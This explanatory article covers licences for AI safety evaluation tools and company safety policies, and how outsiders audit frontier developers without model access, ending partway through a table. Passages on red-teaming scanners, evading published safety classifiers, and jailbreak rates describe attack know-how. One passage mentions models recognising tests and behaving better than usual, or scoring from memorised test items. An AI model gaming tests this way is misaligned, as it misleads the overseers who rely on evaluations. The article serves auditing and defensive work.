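# Open-source licensing and independent audit of AI safety frameworks when access to models is restricted

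## What can be audited, and what a licence permits

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on how they handle the dangers of those models. Each policy sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for, what safeguards follow if a model has them, and who decides. Companies, government institutes and non-profit groups also publish software for testing and restraining models, often under licences that let anyone run and change it. In this field, auditing a company means checking from outside whether it does what its policy promises and whether its claims about its models are true.

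Outsiders often cannot use the model they want to audit, because the company sells it only to chosen customers or keeps it for its own staff. They can then have the company's policy and the test software, both free to use, but no way to query the model and check the company's promises. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Developers who give more access usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

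### Two things called a safety framework

The phrase "safety framework" usually means a company's written policy. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies that have published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The first policy dates from September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. Most policies centre on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company must strengthen its protections. OpenAI's policy, in the version METR quotes, has a threshold for models that give people with only basic training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches this threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

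All twelve policies cover deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing in seven. An auditor who checks a company against its own policy therefore has more to check at some companies than at others.

Programmers also use "framework" to mean reusable code that others build on. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has a framework of this kind called *Inspect* for evaluating large language models. It includes ready-made parts for writing prompts, letting a model use tools, holding a conversation over several turns and having a model grade the answers.

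Calling a safety framework "open" can mean that anyone may copy a document, or that anyone may run a program. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a policy for an imaginary developer. METR has released it into the public domain, so any company may copy its wording. The document contains no software and describes no real model. Using "safety framework" only for the written policy and "safety code" for the software avoids confusion.

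### Five layers an auditor may want

Policy text and code are two of the five layers of evidence. The others are the test data, the model itself and the company's internal records.

The code puts tasks to a model, logs what the model does and scores the result. Safety code also includes classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers and block the harmful ones. Test data, meaning the tasks and the marking schemes, are a separate layer because a developer can publish the code and hold back the questions. Plenty of test data is public. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* presents a repository of dozens of evaluations on subjects from mathematics to cybersecurity. Less is public on the most dangerous subjects. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how they think someone might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons, because those details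 could help an attacker.

The model's settings include the standing instructions it receives before any user input, the filters around it, and the tools it can call. A model can behave quite differently under different settings, so a test result holds only for the combination of model and settings tested. Internal records include test results, notes of who approved a release and on what grounds, and security arrangements. Staff can supply some of this evidence in interviews.

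Access to the model would not be enough for an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an assessor draws a conclusion about the whole organisation from one component. A model might pass every test while the company guards the model's parameters poorly against theft or skips an approval step that its own policy requires. An auditor could find such failures only through the company's records and the people who keep them.

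### Copyright and the main kinds of licence

Copyright reserves nearly all rights in a work to its author unless the author says otherwise. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, protection applies automatically, without registration, according to the *Summary of the Berne Convention* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The Intellectual Property Office of Ireland states that this holds for software too. In the United States, *17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works* gives only the owner the right to copy a work, prepare new works from it and distribute copies to the public, subject to listed exceptions.

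Publishing code on the web therefore does not by itself give others permission to use it. According to *No License*, guidance from the code-sharing site GitHub, software without a licence generally comes with no permission to use, change or share it. GitHub's terms let other users view a public project and "fork" it, or make their own copy on the site, but that does not amount to a licence. An auditor can read a company's unlicensed test code there and point out its faults, but running an altered version is a legal risk. Policy text poses fewer problems, because an auditor can compare it with the company's conduct without copying anything, and the Berne Convention allows some quotation.

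A licence is the owner's permission, given in advance to anyone who keeps to its terms. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, impose the fewest conditions. They let everyone do nearly anything with the software for free. Blue Oak Council's *The Blue Oak Guide to Copyleft* says this includes building new software on it and selling that new software or keeping it secret.

Copyleft licences also require anyone who redistributes the software, changed or not, to pass on the same freedom to copy and change it. GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains that without this duty, a middleman could alter free software and sell the result as a closed product. The duty is less useful to an auditor than it sounds, because in most copyleft licences it begins only when someone distributes a copy, according to the Open Source Initiative, the body that approves open-source licences. A company that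 modifies a copyleft test tool and runs it in-house can normally keep the changes to itself. The Affero GPL also covers people who use the program over a network, but the duty it adds still concerns the program's source code.

Source-available licences give outsiders the right to read the code but withhold other rights. *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License*, by the Open Source Initiative's board, classes them as proprietary. Its example is the software company Elastic, which moved its products away from the Apache licence so that it could stop cloud companies from selling them as a service. More recently, the *Open Core Ventures Source Available License Version 1.0* (2026) requires a commercial agreement with the owner for use "in production". A lawyerly reader comments in annotations to that text that the law seems to impose no definition of "production". The parties, or in the end a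 court, would have to decide whether a paid audit counts as production.

Non-commercial licences raise a similar doubt. Creative Commons writes the most common licences of this type, and its *NonCommercial interpretation* defines non-commercial use as use "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". Creative Commons says the test is the purpose of the use, not the identity of the user. A for-profit firm may therefore run a non-commercial test set for a purpose that qualifies, while a charity that sells audits may be excluded. The licence cannot take away what copyright law already allows, so where the law permits copying for criticism, a paid critic may still reproduce parts of the test set.

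A public-domain dedication goes further than any licence because the owner gives up copyright altogether. The usual choice is Creative Commons Zero (CC0), which METR used for its example policy. Some countries do not let authors waive copyright, so CC0 includes a fallback licence with much the same effect. The Open Source Initiative advises against CC0 for software because the text explicitly reserves patent rights, but this hardly matters for a policy document.

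### Why open source excludes nobody

Software is open source, in the strict sense, only if its licence meets ten criteria, two of which bear directly on audits. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) bars licences from discriminating against any person or group and from restricting use of the program in a particular field of work. The stated reason for the first rule is that the open-source process benefits most when the widest range of people can contribute. The second is mainly meant to prevent "license traps" that would shut out commercial users.

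These rules are useful to someone checking a company's safety code. A developer that releases a test tool under an approved licence cannot bar a competitor, a hostile journalist or a paid auditor from running it. It also cannot require a non-disclosure agreement as a condition of the licence, because another criterion forbids closing up software that way. According to the annotations, independent peer review requires more than reading the code, because people must also be able to experiment with the software and redistribute their changes. A source-available test tool that an auditor may read but not alter does not meet this requirement.

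Open-source licences also give access to people with bad intentions, as the Open Source Initiative openly states. This gives developers a reason to keep some safety code closed, because a classifier that blocks requests for weapons advice is easier to evade for someone who can study a copy of it. A developer who adds a licence clause against misuse can no longer call the release open source. An open-source licence may include a warning that users must obey export control laws, but it may not make those restrictions part of its own terms.

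### Evaluation, verification and audit

An evaluation usually means a test of what a model does or can do. Brundage and colleagues use the word slightly more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Verification is narrower and means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. They describe an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, to assure others that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

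A company might promise that, before releasing any new model, it will test whether the model can help with biological weapons. An outsider who asks the model biology questions is performing an evaluation, while one who checks the dates in the test logs against the release date is performing verification. An auditor would draw on both, and would also examine whether the tests were hard enough and whether the right people saw the results before approving the release. An audit needs stated criteria, in this case the company's own policy, and evidence that the company does not control. An auditor who works only from the company's summary has little basis for contradicting it.

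Definitions of an audit vary. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, count exploratory evaluations and monitoring as audits, and they distinguish audits of a company's governance, its security and its models. A company that calls its model "audited" may therefore mean that an outside firm ran some tests. Brundage and colleagues set a much stricter standard for the most advanced companies. They reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for work based on deep, secure access to non-public information, and they grade such audits by how much confidence each can justify.

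Stein and colleagues also divide any audit into three stages: developing the method, collecting the evidence, and judging it. Licences help most with the method, because they let an auditor adapt an existing tool and test set. To collect evidence, the auditor needs access to the company's systems and sometimes its offices.

### How companies restrict access

Restricted access takes several forms, which affect outside auditors differently. In an invitation-only release, the developer picks its customers, and an auditor who isn't invited has no way to apply. A scheme for vetted users is more open, at least in principle, because anyone can apply and the developer then checks who they are and what they want the model for. Regional limits exclude users by location, so an auditor in one country may be unable to repeat a test that a colleague ran in another. When a model is restricted to internal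 use, only the developer's staff can use it, and every outside test needs the developer's cooperation.

Restricting access to a dangerous model can itself be a safeguard, and METR lists it among the measures that companies' policies prescribe against misuse. A company that follows its policy may therefore make the model that most needs checking the hardest for auditors to access. Testing the public products is not an adequate substitute. Brundage and colleagues point out that the systems developers reserve for certain customers may have fewer guardrails than the public ones, and that a model can cause harm without leaving the company.

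### Permission is not access

Suppose a company states in its safety framework that its newest model refuses to help with cyberattacks, but only its own staff can use the model. An outside tester downloads Inspect to check the claim. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), released on 26 September, carries the MIT licence. Under the standard text in SPDX's *MIT License*, anyone who obtains a copy may use, modify, publish and sell the software, provided that the copyright notice and licence text stay with it. The tester may write new cyberattack tests, charge a client for running them and publish the software with those tests, all without asking permission.

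The licence does not give the tester access to the model. It covers "this software and associated documentation files", and the model is neither. The tester has no right to send the model a question, to learn which filters and instructions surround it, or to see the records of the company's own tests. Running the kit on a different model, one whose parameters anyone can download, would show that the kit works but would not test the company's claim.

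A stricter licence on the tool would not change this. The Open Source Initiative explains that copyleft conditions apply only to works derived from the licensed one. A model does not become a derivative of a test program by answering its questions. If the company began to sell access to the model over the internet, the tester would still get answers on the company's terms rather than a copy of the model. Letting people call a program on a server is not generally understood as distributing it.

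A tester whom the company invites to query its model may still be unable to use the best test set, because the set's licence bars commercial use and a client is paying for the work. This is usually a smaller obstacle than lack of access, since the owner of the test set can grant an exception and the tester can write new questions. The tester has no substitute for the model, its settings and the company's records, and needs either the company's agreement or a law that compels the company to open them.

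## Listing the published parts and their licences

An audit of a safety framework starts with a list of every published item relevant to it and the terms that apply to each. The list shows an auditor which work can begin at once, which needs permission, and which evidence only the company holds.

Each entry needs an exact version. The UK AI Security Institute released two versions of Inspect on 26 September 2026, so the name alone would not let anyone repeat the work. Package sites also publish a checksum, a string computed from a file's contents, and an auditor who records it can later show which file the tests used. The entry should also name the owner, the source of any data or models that the code loads, and any separate policy that the licence incorporates. Owners can revise such policies, so the auditor should keep dated copies.

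### Tools that test models

Inspect has three main components, according to Interoperable Europe's *Inspect UK government backed open source AI testing platform*. Datasets hold the prompts and target answers, solvers carry out the tests, and scorers add up the results. The institute chose the MIT licence so that others around the world could run their own tests. Inspect now comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

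Petri, which Anthropic created, tests how a model behaves over long conversations in scenarios that another model makes up. Anthropic announced in *Donating open source Petri* that it had handed development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation non-profit. Anthropic calls Petri open source, but that term covers both the MIT licence and the Affero GPL, which put different duties on a firm that alters a tool and offers it as an online service. Such a firm would need to check the licence file in the current repository first.

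Microsoft's *PyRIT* is a toolkit for finding weaknesses in AI systems through automated scans, multi-turn attacks and human-led testing. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, recorded PyRIT's licence as MIT in September 2025. Microsoft adds a trademark condition that nobody may use its name or logo on a modified version in a way that implies sponsorship.

NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* does a similar job and is licensed under Apache 2.0. It has more than 190 probes, which send prompts designed to make a model fail, and detectors, which check each answer for that failure. Garak can test a model on the auditor's own computer or one that a company offers online, but the auditor usually needs an account and a key from the company to test an online model.

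### Safeguards

NVIDIA also publishes NeMo Guardrails under Apache 2.0. Developers use it to place checks around a model, for example on user prompts, the model's answers and its tool calls. By default, the software sends NVIDIA anonymous usage data, including the model provider's name and which safety features are in use, but never prompts or answers. An auditor who has promised a client confidentiality may want to turn this off, and must do so before the program starts.

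The other three safeguards are classifiers with open weights. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes a model that reads a prompt or an answer, labels it safe or unsafe, and lists the categories of harm involved. Meta licenses the model under its own Llama 4 Community License. To download it from the hosting site Hugging Face, a user must accept that licence and supply a full legal name, date of birth and employer, so an auditor cannot get it there anonymously.

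ShieldGemma 2 classifies images by whether they break a safety policy. According to Google's *ShieldGemma 2 model card*, users must accept Google's licence before downloading the files, though Google processes requests immediately. Under section 3.1 of Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, anyone who passes the model on must bind the next user to the same restrictions. Unlike most open-source licences, the terms count offering the model over the internet as passing it on. An audit firm that ran its own version of ShieldGemma as a web service would therefore have to include Google's restrictions in its customers' contracts. Under section 3.2, Google also reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms.

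OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes under the Apache 2.0 licence, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) also lists a separate usage policy. Most classifiers learn one fixed policy from thousands of labelled examples. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), this one takes the policy as text along with the content to judge, and outputs a verdict with its reasoning. An auditor can therefore write and apply a new policy without retraining the model.

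### Policy documents

The two policy texts with the freest terms are not safety frameworks as this field uses the term. One is OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, for instance when a user's wishes conflict with a developer's instructions. OpenAI dedicated the text to the public domain under CC0 and released the prompts it had used to test models against it (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*). *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document "our formal framework for model behavior", so readers may confuse it with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

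Anthropic released *Claude's constitution*, its text on Claude's values and conduct, under CC0. The company wrote it for its mainline, general-access models, and some models built for specialised uses do not fully fit it. An auditor who wants to hold a restricted model to the constitution must first find out whether it applies to that model.

The safety frameworks include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Ordinary copyright applies unless a framework grants broader rights, so publishing an annotated full copy or adapting the text for another company could require permission. METR's example policy is in the public domain, which makes it safer to adapt.

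| Published part | Licence | What an auditor may do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect 0.3.271 | MIT | Run, change, share and sell it | Access to any restricted model |
| Petri | Open source, according to Anthropic; exact terms in the current repository | Run, change and share it, on that licence's conditions | The real instructions and software around the model under test |
| PyRIT | MIT, as recorded in September 2025 | Run, change, share and sell it, without implying Microsoft's sponsorship | Access to any restricted model |
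| garak 0.18.0 | Apache 2.0 | Run, change, share and sell it | Larger data and model files, which sit elsewhere |
| NeMo Guardrails | Apache 2.0 | Run, change, share and sell it | The settings that a given company uses |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 Community License | Run, change and charge for work with it, within Meta's use policy and regional limits | The in-house test set behind Meta's scores |
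| ShieldGemma 2 | Gemma Terms of Use | Run, change and share it, passing on Google's restrictions | A clear right to try to defeat the filter |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Apache 2.0, plus a usage policy | Run, change, share and sell it | OpenAI's internal classifier and the policies it applies |
| OpenAI Model Spec | CC0 | Copy and adapt it for any purpose | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities |
| Claude's constitution | CC0 | Copy and adapt it for any purpose | Rules fully fitted to specialised models |
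| Safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Ordinary copyright, unless the document grants more | Read them, compare them with conduct, quote within the law | Test records and notes of who approved what |

### Three auditors and three licences

An academic in Lyon, a commercial audit firm in London, and a developer in California that competes with Meta might each want to use Inspect, Llama Guard 4, and a set of test questions under the Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial 4.0 licence. They might want to run and change them, publish what they find, and charge for the work.

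Inspect is released under the MIT licence, which gives all three the same broad permission. The London firm may charge for an altered version, and the developer may build Inspect into its own product testing.

The question set's licence affects the academic, the London firm and the Californian developer differently. Loading the questions into a test program copies them, and section 2(a)(1) of the Creative Commons licence permits copying and adapting for non-commercial purposes only. The academic's ordinary research normally qualifies. She may also share an altered set on non-commercial terms if she credits the source, as section 3(a) requires. If she sells the same test to a company as a consultant, she is probably working mainly for payment, which the licence does not permit. The same applies to the London firm's work for paying clients. The firm could run an unpaid study for the public,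 but it is doubtful whether the licence would cover a study meant mainly to attract clients. The Californian developer cannot use the questions to improve a product before selling it. It is less clear whether its research staff could use them only to publish a scientific comparison.

None of the three needs permission to publish a score, because a score does not reproduce any of the questions. Under section 2(a)(2), all three may also quote a few questions in criticism where copyright law allows it.

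The London firm does best with Llama Guard 4. Section 1(a) of Meta's licence lets the firm use, copy and modify the model without paying royalties, and no clause forbids charging clients. The firm owns its modifications under section 5(b). If it gives a client a modified copy, it must include the licence and a notice file and display the words "Built with Llama" under section 1(b). The firm's lawyers may worry more about section 5(c), which requires users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the model.

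The academic faces a regional limit that appears at the end of Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) rather than in the main licence, which incorporates the policy through section 1(b)(iv). Meta does not grant section 1(a) rights in its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. Llama Guard 4 is multimodal, so the exclusion appears to cover it even if she tests only text. It is unclear whether her university is a "company". Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says that an EU resident who works for a non-EU firm may use such models for that job but not for her own purposes. The academic could therefore run the tests as an employee of the London firm but not as a private researcher. Meta invites researchers to ask for an exception, which it decides case by case.

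Under section 2, a developer whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released Llama 4 needs a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. The clause does not apply to a rival that passed the limit later. A smaller rival may run and modify the model and charge for work done with it. If it uses Llama Guard's outputs to train a model that it then releases, that model's name must begin with "Llama", which is an awkward condition for a competitor. The rival would also lose its licence if it sued anyone claiming that Llama infringes its intellectual property.

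No clause requires any of them to show Meta their findings before publication, and section 5(a) lets them use Meta's product names in the usual way to describe the model. All three have a problem, however, if they want to test how easily someone can evade Llama Guard. Item 1(h) of Meta's use policy forbids using Llama 4 to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", which a strict reader could apply to such a test. Meta's warning that attackers may be able to bypass the classifier, and its invitation to report vulnerabilities, count against this reading. But the invitation does not change the licence, and under section 6 Meta may end the licence of a user who breaks it, and that user must then delete the model. An auditor who plans to publish working attacks should get Meta's written consent first.

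### How an inventory goes wrong

The most obvious mistake is to trust a licence label without checking it. Ecosyste.ms' *NeMo-Guardrails* gives the licence as "other", although the same record lists a file named for Apache 2.0 and NVIDIA states that Apache 2.0 applies. A firm that filters tools by such labels would wrongly reject this one. Wrongly assuming that material may be reused is riskier. For example, an auditor may copy a folder of test prompts from a public repository into a new test set without noticing that it has no licence file.

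A model family's name can mislead in the same way. Google announced in *Gemma 4* (2026) that its newest open models would come under Apache 2.0, but ShieldGemma 2 derives from Gemma 3 and stays under the older, stricter terms. An inventory that lists only "Gemma: Apache 2.0" would miss both Google's restrictions on ShieldGemma 2 and the duty to pass them on.

Code and data often have different owners. Garak's developers keep larger data sets and model files outside the main repository, so the Apache licence on the code does not determine the terms for those files. The same caution applies to ready-made evaluations in Inspect that load questions written by others. A single model can also carry different terms depending on where it is hosted. NVIDIA offers Meta's classifier as a hosted trial, *llama-guard-4-12b*, under NVIDIA's trial terms and model licence as well as Meta's licence. NVIDIA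 tells users not to submit confidential information or personal data to the service, which rules it out for testing on a client's real user messages.

Companies also attach conditions to releases that readers take to be open. On a help page, OpenAI states that Apache 2.0 allows broad use of the gpt-oss models, which gpt-oss-safeguard is based on, "subject to our gpt-oss usage policy". Apache 2.0 itself does not list any forbidden uses. If the policy is binding, the release fails the open-source rule against restricting fields of use; if it is not, breaking it does not by itself end the licence. OpenAI's announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard says that anyone may freely use, modify and deploy the models, but does not settle whether the policy is binding, so a cautious auditor would comply with both the licence and the policy.

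Meta's terms are further from open source. On its help page, Meta answers the question of whether Llama is open source by saying that it uses a "bespoke commercial license", but also calls the licence "permissive". The MIT licence, by contrast, has no user limit, regional exclusion or list of forbidden uses. In the Open Source Initiative forum thread *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, one participant objects in particular to the exclusion of Europeans. An inventory should class Llama Guard as open weights under a custom licence.

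The most serious error an auditor can make is to assume that the company runs the code it published. OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard as an open version of an approach it developed for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. The internal tool did slightly better on ToxicChat, a public set of user messages. The open models did slightly better on a set that OpenAI published in 2022, but that difference was not statistically significant.

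An outsider could learn little about OpenAI's products even from identical scores, because Safety Reasoner is only one part of their protection. For subjects such as biology, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, then has Safety Reasoner examine it under the company's detailed policies. In some recent launches, this kind of reasoning used as much as 16 percent of all computing power. An outsider who tests gpt-oss-safeguard examines neither the first filter nor the policy text that OpenAI uses in production. If the first filter misses a dangerous request, Safety Reasoner never receives it. There are technical methods for proving that published code is the code being run, but a licence gives nobody a right to such proof.

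An auditor can use a published policy text as a standard to measure a model against, but not as evidence that the model meets it. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, for example, acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to the document's ideals.

### Should companies publish their safety code?

Supporters of publication argue first that more people will look for faults. Vinay Rao, technology chief of ROOST, a group that develops open safety tools, says in OpenAI's announcement that organisations "deserve to freely study, modify and use critical safety technologies". One weakness they could study is in Llama Guard 4, a classifier that in Meta's own tests caught 69 percent of unsafe answers in English but only 43 percent on average across seven other languages. Outsiders cannot repeat that measurement because Meta used an in-house test set, but anyone the licence covers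 can download the model and test it on their own examples in, say, Hindi or Thai.

Publishing material does not guarantee that qualified people will examine it, and the terms of publication affect who does. In February 2019, for example, the national postal company, Swiss Post, released the source code of Switzerland's electronic voting system, but required researchers to register and accept conditions on how they disclosed flaws. Some specialists refused, and copies of the code soon circulated outside the programme. In March, three researchers who had not joined it, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague, reported a serious flaw. An insider could have forged the mathematical proof that nobody had altered votes while the system shuffled them. When Swiss Post began publishing a new version in 2021, it dropped the registration requirement and let researchers publish their findings.

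The Swiss case is an imperfect parallel for AI safeguards, because exploiting that flaw required inside access, while anyone who can download a classifier can practise evading it. But the case suggests that a company that wants tough criticism should not make critics give up control over their findings. Meta's and Google's terms do not restrict publication, but they make it unclear whether the testing itself is allowed. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* bars attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters". The clause appears in a list of dangerous, illegal or malicious activities, so a good-faith tester could argue that it does not apply, but a careful university lawyer might still advise against the project.

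Reuse is a second argument for openness, with more direct evidence. According to NVIDIA's *garak*, many companies have built successful products on the scanner. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have used Petri. A small audit firm that starts from these tools can spend its money on new tests instead of software for sending prompts and logging answers.

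Shared tools should also make results easier to compare, because two auditors can put the same questions to two models and mark the answers in the same way. Comparison works less well for safeguards. Meta publishes no scores for competing classifiers, saying that each company trains its classifier on a different policy. A comparison would count a classifier that ignores medical advice as failing, even though its owner may have intended that. Gpt-oss-safeguard partly avoids the problem because an auditor can give it any policy, including a competitor's.

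The main argument against publication is that attackers can study the code too. Someone who has a classifier's parameters can calculate which small changes to a request make it look safer, and can try millions of variants in private. If the classifier were only available through a hosted service, they would have to send each attempt to the company, which can notice and block the account. An attack developed on a published classifier may also work on the company's secret one if the two are closely related.

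Defenders of openness often cite the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This only partly applies to safeguards, because a cryptographer can replace a leaked key in seconds, while a company whose classifier has a known weakness may need to gather new examples and retrain it. OpenAI's design partly addresses this problem, since the company can publish the classifier, keep its own policy text private and change that text without retraining. But an attacker might still guess much of the policy, and could study the published model's weaknesses. The stronger reply is that no company should rely on one classifier. Publishing one layer of protection does less harm when there are others, but outsiders usually cannot check whether the others exist.

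The second danger is that test questions and answers leak into training data. If a developer's next model learns from web pages that contain them, it can score well from memory, and the test is then a poor measure of how the model would handle a new question. On a test for dangerous knowledge, the model might instead learn to refuse the published questions while still answering similar ones.

Test authors can replace old questions, and Petri 2.0 added 70 new scenarios. Petri also generates new conversations each time, so models have less fixed text to memorise. Neither measure stops a model from recognising a test and behaving better than usual. Anthropic therefore added a component called Dish, which can run the tests with the standing instructions and surrounding software that the model has in actual use. An outside auditor may have neither for a restricted model, so the published tool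 works best for people the company has already given access.

Both dangers concern particular contents more than the software as a whole. A program that sends questions, records answers and adds up marks gives an attacker little help, so companies have a weak case for keeping it closed. The case is much stronger for detailed questions about weapons, unreleased test sets and the exact settings of a safeguard in use. A company can publish the program under MIT or Apache 2.0 and show the sensitive material to selected auditors under contract. But other outsiders then cannot repeat the most important tests and must rely on the company's chosen auditors.

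## Checking a written safety framework from public documents

An outsider with no access to a company's model can still compare the company's safety framework with everything else the company publishes. Anyone can carry out or repeat this kind of audit. It can show that a company broke a public promise, but usually not whether the company's unpublished tests were any good.

### Splitting a policy into claims

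The auditor starts by breaking the policy into single claims, because one sentence often contains several. A company might write that it will test each new model for biological risks before release and publish the results. It could run the tests late, or run them on time and never publish the results, so the auditor lists testing, timing and publication separately. METR's list of elements common to these policies, which includes when and how often a company tests its models, who oversees compliance, and how the company updates the policy, helps an auditor notice gaps.

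The auditor should then write down a criterion for each claim before looking at the evidence. Definitions matter because companies set different thresholds for serious harm. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold for catastrophic misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence, while its Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet legal duties, starts at about fifty deaths or $1 billion, so an auditor has to state which document a claim comes from.

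Most of the evidence is in system cards, the reports on tests and safeguards that developers publish with a model. Some companies also publish risk reports that cover several models. Surveys can add facts that matter for restricted models. For example, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

The auditor marks each claim met, unmet or uncheckable. Mistral, a French developer, signed the Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework but had not published one by 3 June 2026, so that promise is unmet. A promise to protect a model's parameters from theft is usually uncheckable, because companies rarely disclose how much they spend on this. "Uncheckable" does not imply that the company did anything wrong. For each uncheckable claim, the auditor should note which document would settle the question, so that the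 notes can serve as a list of requests if the company later offers access.

### A promise by xAI, from text to verdict

xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that the company had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. The framework was then still a draft from February. xAI published the final version on 20 August, too late to govern a release in July, so the auditor has to work from the draft.

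xAI claims to share the results of its evaluations. A reasonable criterion is that, by the day of release, a public document gives Grok 4's results for the dangers that the framework covers. Companies normally put such results in a system card or a model card, a similar but often shorter document. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, and Stelling and colleagues treat this as a failure to follow through. The criterion was therefore unmet at release. Publishing a card later would end the breach, but the breach would still count because people were already using the model.

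xAI might reply that a draft binds nobody, or that it shared the results privately. The auditor should record any such reply next to the verdict and check whether the wording promised publication or only some form of sharing. Whether xAI ran adequate tests before the release is a separate claim, and the missing card leaves it uncheckable.

The draft also contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests had exceeded those thresholds a month earlier. An auditor who read only the final version would not find the thresholds.

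### Scoring twelve frameworks

The same study scores the frameworks of all twelve companies that published one after the Seoul summit. Its authors worked at SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management. They left out system cards and research papers to focus on lasting commitments and to avoid favouring companies that publish a lot.

The researchers used 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. Each criterion has a checklist, and a framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on it. A framework that never mentions the subject scores 0, and one that covers it moderately well but with important gaps scores 50. Firm promises score higher than optional ones. One researcher scored the first three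 areas and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can find the specific judgements they disagree with.

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
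| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

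The median score is 18 percent. Scores are low partly because the authors chose demanding standards from industries with decades of practice. They also calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it adopted the best provision any company already has for each criterion. The room for improvement is largest in governance, where the median is 20 percent and the best provisions together would earn 75 percent.

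Several of the weaknesses affect an outside auditor. No company states how likely a severe harm would have to be before it became unacceptable. None sets a substantial measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Without such a limit, an auditor who found that one attack in twenty succeeded could not tell whether the company had broken its policy.

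The frameworks also contain little about dangers other than familiar ones such as weapons and cyberattacks. Nine companies scored 0 on looking for previously unknown risks, and none scored above 10 percent. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6 percent. Seven companies scored 0 on internal audit, and all twelve scored 0 on letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

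### Promises of outside audits, and later versions

Companies make very different promises about external audits. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 percent because it commits to yearly external audits of whether it follows its safety framework. The authors disclose that SaferAI helped write that framework, which is a reason to read their published reasoning for G42's score with particular care.

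Anthropic scored 75 percent for committing to outside compliance reviews about once a year. The reviews cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer might confirm that Anthropic wrote a required report and sent it to the right people, without judging whether the safeguards in it worked. OpenAI scored 50 percent because it promises outside checks of its security controls and safeguards, but no audit of whether it follows the framework as a whole. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each scored 10 percent because they mention that they may use outside experts but don't commit to an independent audit.

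Three of these six companies have since replaced the text the study scored. The table uses the versions the Future of Life Institute listed on 3 June 2026. The institute does not cover G42.

| Company | External audit score | Text scored | Text on 3 June 2026 | Does the score still fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Outside the institute's list | Needs a check against G42's current text |
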